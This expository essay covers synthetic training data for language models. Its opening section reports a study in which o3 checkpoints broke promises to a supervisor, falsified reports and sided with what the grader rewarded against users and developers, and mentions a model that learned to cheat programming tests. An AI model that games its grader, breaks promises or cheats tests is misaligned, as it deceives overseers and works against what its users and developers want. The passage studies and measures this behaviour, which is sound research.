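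A more general risk is that a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users and developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. In one experiment, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the second learned the reverse. If the model acts only on what its developers want, the first copy should be more honest.

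The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
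| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

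As a further check, the researchers tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one coding-style test, beliefs about the grader changed this model's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. They also don't show how o3 would behave after safety training. But when rewards replace examples, the model may learn to satisfy whatever assigns the reward, and the results do measure this drawback.

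Adding more varied tasks may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences can earn as much reward as one that does what its developers intend, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that teaching principles would prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. A developer can reduce the harm by making the grader reward what people want, but checking the grader requires real cases that people have judged, including the rare ones where it is most likely to be wrong.

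## Do better models make better synthetic data, and how soon?

Many faults in synthetic data come from the models that write or check it, so one might expect those faults to disappear as models improve. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this argument at an investment conference in 2023. According to Fortune (2025), he acknowledged that the company would run out of content to train on, but said it should be all right once it got past the "synthetic data event horizon", by which he meant the point at which a model can produce good training data.

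The rest of what Altman said was more cautious. In AssemblyAI's transcript of the talk, he added that developers will need new techniques, because training larger models on more internet text will stop working when the text runs out. In a later interview reported by The Decoder, he said it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. He thought the more important problem was how to learn more from less data.

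### Why there might be a threshold

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "staircase of improvement", in which each model helps write the training data for the next, in a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Karpathy argued that models first have to be large because internet text mixes examples of reasoning with an enormous number of facts, and they have to absorb both. A large model could then help rewrite the text in a form that is easier to learn from. He expected that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on the perfect dataset at the end of this process, though it might not remember all its chemistry.

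Others have argued in online discussions that the process needs a minimum level of reasoning to start. A model could write a thousand conclusions that follow from one observation and learn from them, much as students learn from exercises. A weak model's conclusions would soon stop matching the facts, while a stronger model's, above the threshold, would mostly be sound. People who make this argument accept that a model can't generate new observations about the world.

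The argument relies on four claims about better models:

- They make fewer mistakes, so more of their examples are right.
- They judge answers better, so fewer wrong examples get through.
- They follow instructions better, so a developer who asks for varied examples will get them.
- They know more about the world, so they can write about cases that a weaker model would miss.

A simple calculation shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model chooses the right one 60% of the time. If it answers each question 25 times and the developer keeps the most common answer, that answer will be right about 85% of the time. A successor that learns these answers will be equally accurate, and after another round the next model will almost always be right. But if the first model starts below the threshold of 50%, say at 40%, accuracy falls to about 15% after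 one round and to almost nothing after two.

The same calculation shows why passing the threshold on average isn't enough. If a model is right 60% of the time on routine questions and 40% of the time on rare ones, this process will make it almost always right about the routine questions and almost always wrong about the rare ones.

### Larger generators barely improve rewriting

The most direct test of the argument is to change only the generator. Niklaus and colleagues did this by having five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 turn the same web pages into mathematical word problems. They then trained student models of four sizes on equal mixtures of these problems and real pages. The table gives each student's average score.

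| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak, but generators above 1 billion parameters are not reliably better than the 1-billion-parameter one. For the largest student, the 12-billion-parameter generator leads it by only 0.21 points, which is within the normal variation between repeated runs.

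Larger students might still benefit from larger generators. In the table, the 27-billion-parameter generator always does worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, but the gap shrinks as the student grows, from 0.64 points to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.16. These differences are too small to prove anything, but they are a reason not to assume the result would hold for a student with hundreds of billions of parameters.

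*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared Llama 3 generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each rewrote web pages either in a clear, encyclopedic style or as questions and answers, and the researchers trained about 200 student models on mixtures with up to 20% synthetic text. The 8-billion-parameter generator consistently produced better data than the smallest one. The 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one on questions and answers, and consistently worse on the encyclopedic style. The student models had 1 billion parameters and were each trained on 5 billion tokens, at most 1 billion of them synthetic.

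DatologyAI found a small benefit from size in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Its students scored 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion, compared with 45.5% without synthetic data. The company also compared four generators from different developers:

| Generator | Its own benchmark score | Its student's score |
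|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The generator with the lowest score produced the best data, which suggests that ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to choose a generator for rewriting. The students' scores differ by only one percentage point, too little to show that weaker generators are better.

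The studies disagree about where the improvement stops. It stopped at about 1 billion parameters for Gemma, 3 billion in DatologyAI's experiment and 8 billion in the other Llama comparison. The studies used different prompts, student models and tests, so there is probably no single minimum size.

The difficulty of the instructions matters too. One prompt, from *Recycling the Web*, asks the generator to analyse a page and plan improvements before rewriting it. When Niklaus and colleagues used this prompt, student models trained on the rewritten pages scored 13.29 if the generator was the 270-million-parameter Gemma, 13.72 if it was the 1-billion version and 14.58 if it was the 4-billion version. This may help explain why *Recycling the Web* concluded that rewriting needs large models while Niklaus and colleagues concluded that it often doesn't.

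Even if a larger generator helped slightly, the benefit might not justify the extra compute. Niklaus and colleagues' most efficient combination of generator and format took 8 GPU-days, while the planning prompt with the largest Gemma took more than 15 GPU-months. A developer with a fixed budget could use a small generator to rewrite many more documents.

### What the rewriting experiments don't test

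These results are weaker evidence against the argument than they appear, because the experiments mostly test whether a model can follow a simple instruction, which small models already do fairly well. Tramel describes the generator's job in rewriting as "reformatting, not reasoning". The document supplies the facts, so a generator that knows more has little chance to use its knowledge, and it doesn't have to judge whether an answer is correct.

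The student models were also small, and a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to learn the subtler patterns in a better generator's text. The tests measured general ability, so they would miss most improvements on rare facts.

None of these comparisons included a leading model from 2026. The largest generator was a 70-billion-parameter model from the 2024 Llama 3 family. DatologyAI expects larger generators to offer deeper knowledge, better reasoning and more varied content. It also warns that its result may not apply to more sophisticated methods or harder tests.

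The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator throughout. But when they made the student five times larger, the benefit of two methods that combine generated text into long documents grew. If synthetic data helped only because the generator was much stronger than the student, which is one worry about it, the benefit should have shrunk. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B became better at a factual task by training on its own rewrites, so a generator doesn't always have to be stronger than its student.

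One of their methods requires more of the generator than rewriting does. It splits a document into pieces, and the generator writes the reasoning that leads from each piece to the next. With 32 generated texts per document, this helped as much as having 1.8 times as much real text, compared with 1.48 times for ordinary rewriting. Kim and colleagues were more concerned here that the student was benefiting from the generator's greater ability. Repeating the experiment with several generators would show how much that ability matters.

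### Do stronger teachers write better reasoning?

Worked solutions should be a fairer test of a model's ability, because the generator, or teacher, has to solve the problem itself. Researchers call its written reasoning a trace.

Studies conflict on whether stronger models make better teachers. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gave three teachers the same problems from the OpenThoughts collection. The strongest, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, produced the best student, and QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, produced the worst. But in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which paired many teachers with many students, QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than models with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Neither a teacher's size nor its own reasoning scores reliably predicted how much its students improved.

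The match between teacher and student may explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a student with only 3 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be ineffective for a student with 14 billion. Teachers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, whose reasoning style was unfamiliar to the students, also often gave worse results.

An unfamiliar style can make training less efficient because a student learns to predict the teacher's exact words as well as its method. Suppose two 200-token solutions use the same method, but only one is written in a style familiar to the student. The student gives each token of the familiar solution a probability of 0.5, which is 1 bit of surprise per token, or 200 bits in total. It gives each token of the unfamiliar one 0.1, which is about 3.3 bits per token, or 664 bits. The extra 464 bits come from the difference in style,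 and learning that style doesn't improve the student's mathematics.

*TraceForge* (2026) tested this idea with recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It kept the teacher's answers but replaced the teacher's reasoning with traces in the style of the student's own model family. This raised the student's scores on two programming tests by 3.7 and 7.1 points but hardly changed its scores on three knowledge tests.

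The way the traces were written made a much larger difference. Using exactly the same answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, students trained on traces in their own family's style scored 59.15 and 60.05, while those trained on the other traces scored 3.66 and 6.61. Scores that low probably mean the other traces made the students worse rather than just failing to help. A developer could therefore buy answers from one of the strongest available models and still end up with a student that can barely program.

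*TraceForge* concludes that a teacher's ability is "necessary but not sufficient". Its evidence that ability isn't sufficient is good, but its evidence that it's necessary is weaker. Qwen-Max, a capable teacher writing its own traces, did much worse than a stronger teacher whose answers came with traces in the student's style. Because the two teachers differed in both ability and trace style, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results comes from ability.

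Better models may help solve the style problem too, since they can imitate other styles. But someone has to notice the problem and ask for a different style. A teacher model's best solution isn't necessarily the most useful one for a particular student model.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

The case for better models is much stronger when the generator has to solve difficult problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem is to calculate the Page time of a particular black hole model. Solving it involves finding a related paper, adapting its equations from five dimensions to four, and solving them numerically, with care near the points where they break down.

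The table shows how many problems three models solved with and without access to the internet.

| Model | With internet | Without internet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 54% | 50% |

GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average. Internet access had little effect, which Chandra and colleagues take to mean that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. This supports the claim that better models know more, at least about subjects with a large published literature.

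If these success rates held for 10,000 similar problems, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash would write 4,600 wrong solutions and GPT-6 Astra would write 200. After filtering by a checker that accepts 98% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted solutions from DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash would still be wrong, compared with 0.2% of those from GPT-6 Astra.

Altman said in 2023 that training was starting to need feedback from smart experts. But experts make mistakes too, so a developer with a very accurate model has to decide what to do when the model and the experts disagree. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and the human answer key is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 7% of problems, and the model will be right in about 71% of those cases. A developer who automatically discarded every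 answer that differed from the key would mostly discard correct answers, probably to the problems that people find hardest.

But people still had to supply the problems. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. A capable model could probably learn to do this too. Chandra and colleagues then converted symbolic answers into numbers so they could check them without another language model. Even so, they later found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

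The collection also isn't a representative sample of physics. The organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields have more hard calculations with checkable answers than others. Seven of the 50 problems are about quantum field theory and only two are about particle physics. A model that solved all 50 could generate thousands of correct solutions with the same imbalance. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory and chosen a question to apply it to. By October 2026, AI agents working on their own had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

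### Is the lack of variety a limit of ability?

More capable models are clearly more accurate on hard problems and can attempt more difficult ones. They are probably better at judging answers too, since a model that can solve a problem can compare its own solution with another. There is no comparable evidence that they produce more human variety or more realistic proportions. Newer releases in the main model families show no clear trend towards more varied answers, and larger models weren't significantly better at role-playing users.

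One explanation is that developers train models for purposes other than generating data. An assistant's users usually want one good answer, so a model that gives everyone the same good answer can be very successful. If the training objective favours a narrow range of answers, a model that learns it better will produce less varied data.

In one small example, Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3 and SmolLM2 write word problems. In a sample of 1,000, all of Qwen 3's outputs contained both a problem and a solution, as the prompt required, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But Qwen 3's problems had repetitive openings, and the student model trained on its more uniform dataset did worse. For simulated users, too, training seems to matter more than general ability, since larger simulators were clearly better only when researchers had fitted them to real conversations.

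Missing information is a separate problem. Suppose 5% of a support desk's real requests are critical. A model with no access to the company's log estimates 8% when asked, but makes only 0.5% of its generated requests critical. Let P be the real proportions, B the model's beliefs about them and Q the proportions in its output. Total variation distance obeys the inequality

distance(P, Q) ≤ distance(P, B) + distance(B, Q).

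If we count only critical and other requests, the distance between the real proportions and the model's estimates is 0.03, and the distance between its estimates and its output is 0.075. Different training could bring the output closer to the estimates, as could a program that draws each kind of request with the probability the model gave. But only information about real requests can reliably bring the estimates closer to the real proportions.

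A better model may need less of that information. It might have learned from product recalls and customer reviews that a certain battery is prone to overheating, and so make a better estimate than a weaker model could. But two companies selling the same product can receive different requests because one has older customers or a better manual. If the model has no information about these differences, it will give both companies the same estimated proportions, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

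Better instruction-following helps only once a developer knows what to ask for. A strong model can make 50 of 1,000 requests critical if told to, but the developer has to get the 5% figure from another source.

### When will human text run out?

The urgency of the need for synthetic data depends partly on how much human text is left. In January 2025, Fortune reported Elon Musk's claim that AI developers had exhausted it in 2024. The 2024 version of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, predicts that it will run out between 2026 and 2032, though Fortune gave the range as 2028 to 2032. Website owners may bring the date forward by restricting access. A Data Provenance Initiative study of 14,000 web domains found that many sources of AI datasets were limiting the use of their text.

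The answer also depends on which text is counted. Tramel estimated in February 2026 that about 15 trillion tokens of filtered web text were available, less than the 20 trillion that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Epoch AI forecast covers all public human text, including much that developers would normally filter out, so good web text can run short well before public text as a whole does.

Developers can train on the same text more than once, but not indefinitely. Most leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. According to Tramel, repetition becomes harmful for these models after about two passes, and for other models after about four. Two passes over 15 trillion tokens would provide 30 trillion. Recent models use roughly 36 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 36 trillion. On these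 rough figures, a developer using only filtered web text would already be somewhat short.

The shortage hasn't visibly stopped progress. Tramel contrasts two statements. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pretraining as it then existed would end because there is "but one internet". In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the team had seen. This doesn't show that synthetic text caused the improvement, since Google could also have improved the model's design or its selection of real text.

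Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to generating more synthetic data. Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator produces a billion tokens for $14 to $35 on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which were standard in 2024, and for $0.75 to $3.70 on the newer B200. At those prices, 10 trillion tokens would cost $140,000 to $350,000 on the H100 and $7,500 to $37,000 on the B200. Tramel expects the cost to fall another tenfold by 2028.

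But text that is inexpensive to generate isn't always useful. Tramel warns that the benefit levels off when a developer keeps generating the same format. He cites an experiment in which a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on facts presented in many ways, such as timelines, concept maps and mnemonics. It matched a Llama model with 405 billion parameters at recalling rare facts. The better training material made up for a fiftyfold difference in size, but it still had to contain the facts.

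So we can't use the date when human text runs out to predict when synthetic data will be good enough to replace it. Small models from 2024 were already good enough to be useful for rewriting. For data about how people behave, a developer couldn't use a trillion more tokens of old web text to find out what customers will ask about a product released next month.

### What would automated research change?

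If AI systems soon automate much of AI research, as some forecasters expect, they could speed up improvements to synthetic data. Automated researchers could write checkers, test thousands of prompts, compare generators on much larger student models than people have had time to try, and work out which style of reasoning suits each student. Progress would be fastest where experiments need only computing time and their results are easy to measure.

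The overall gain would depend on which steps remained slow. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new dataset, spending 9 on research and programming and 3 on recording how real customers behave. If AI makes the research and programming ten times as fast, the project will take 3.9 months, about a third of the original time. Even if the research and programming took no time, the project would still take 3 months.

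Rare events set a stricter limit. If a problem occurs in one of every thousand requests, a support desk that receives 100 requests a day needs 30 days, or 3,000 requests, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the problem's frequency to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 requests, or more than two and a half years. An automated researcher might shorten this by finding old records, combining data from several companies or making better predictions from each request. But it can't make customers report problems sooner, and if the product changes during those years, some of the data will be out of date before collection ends.
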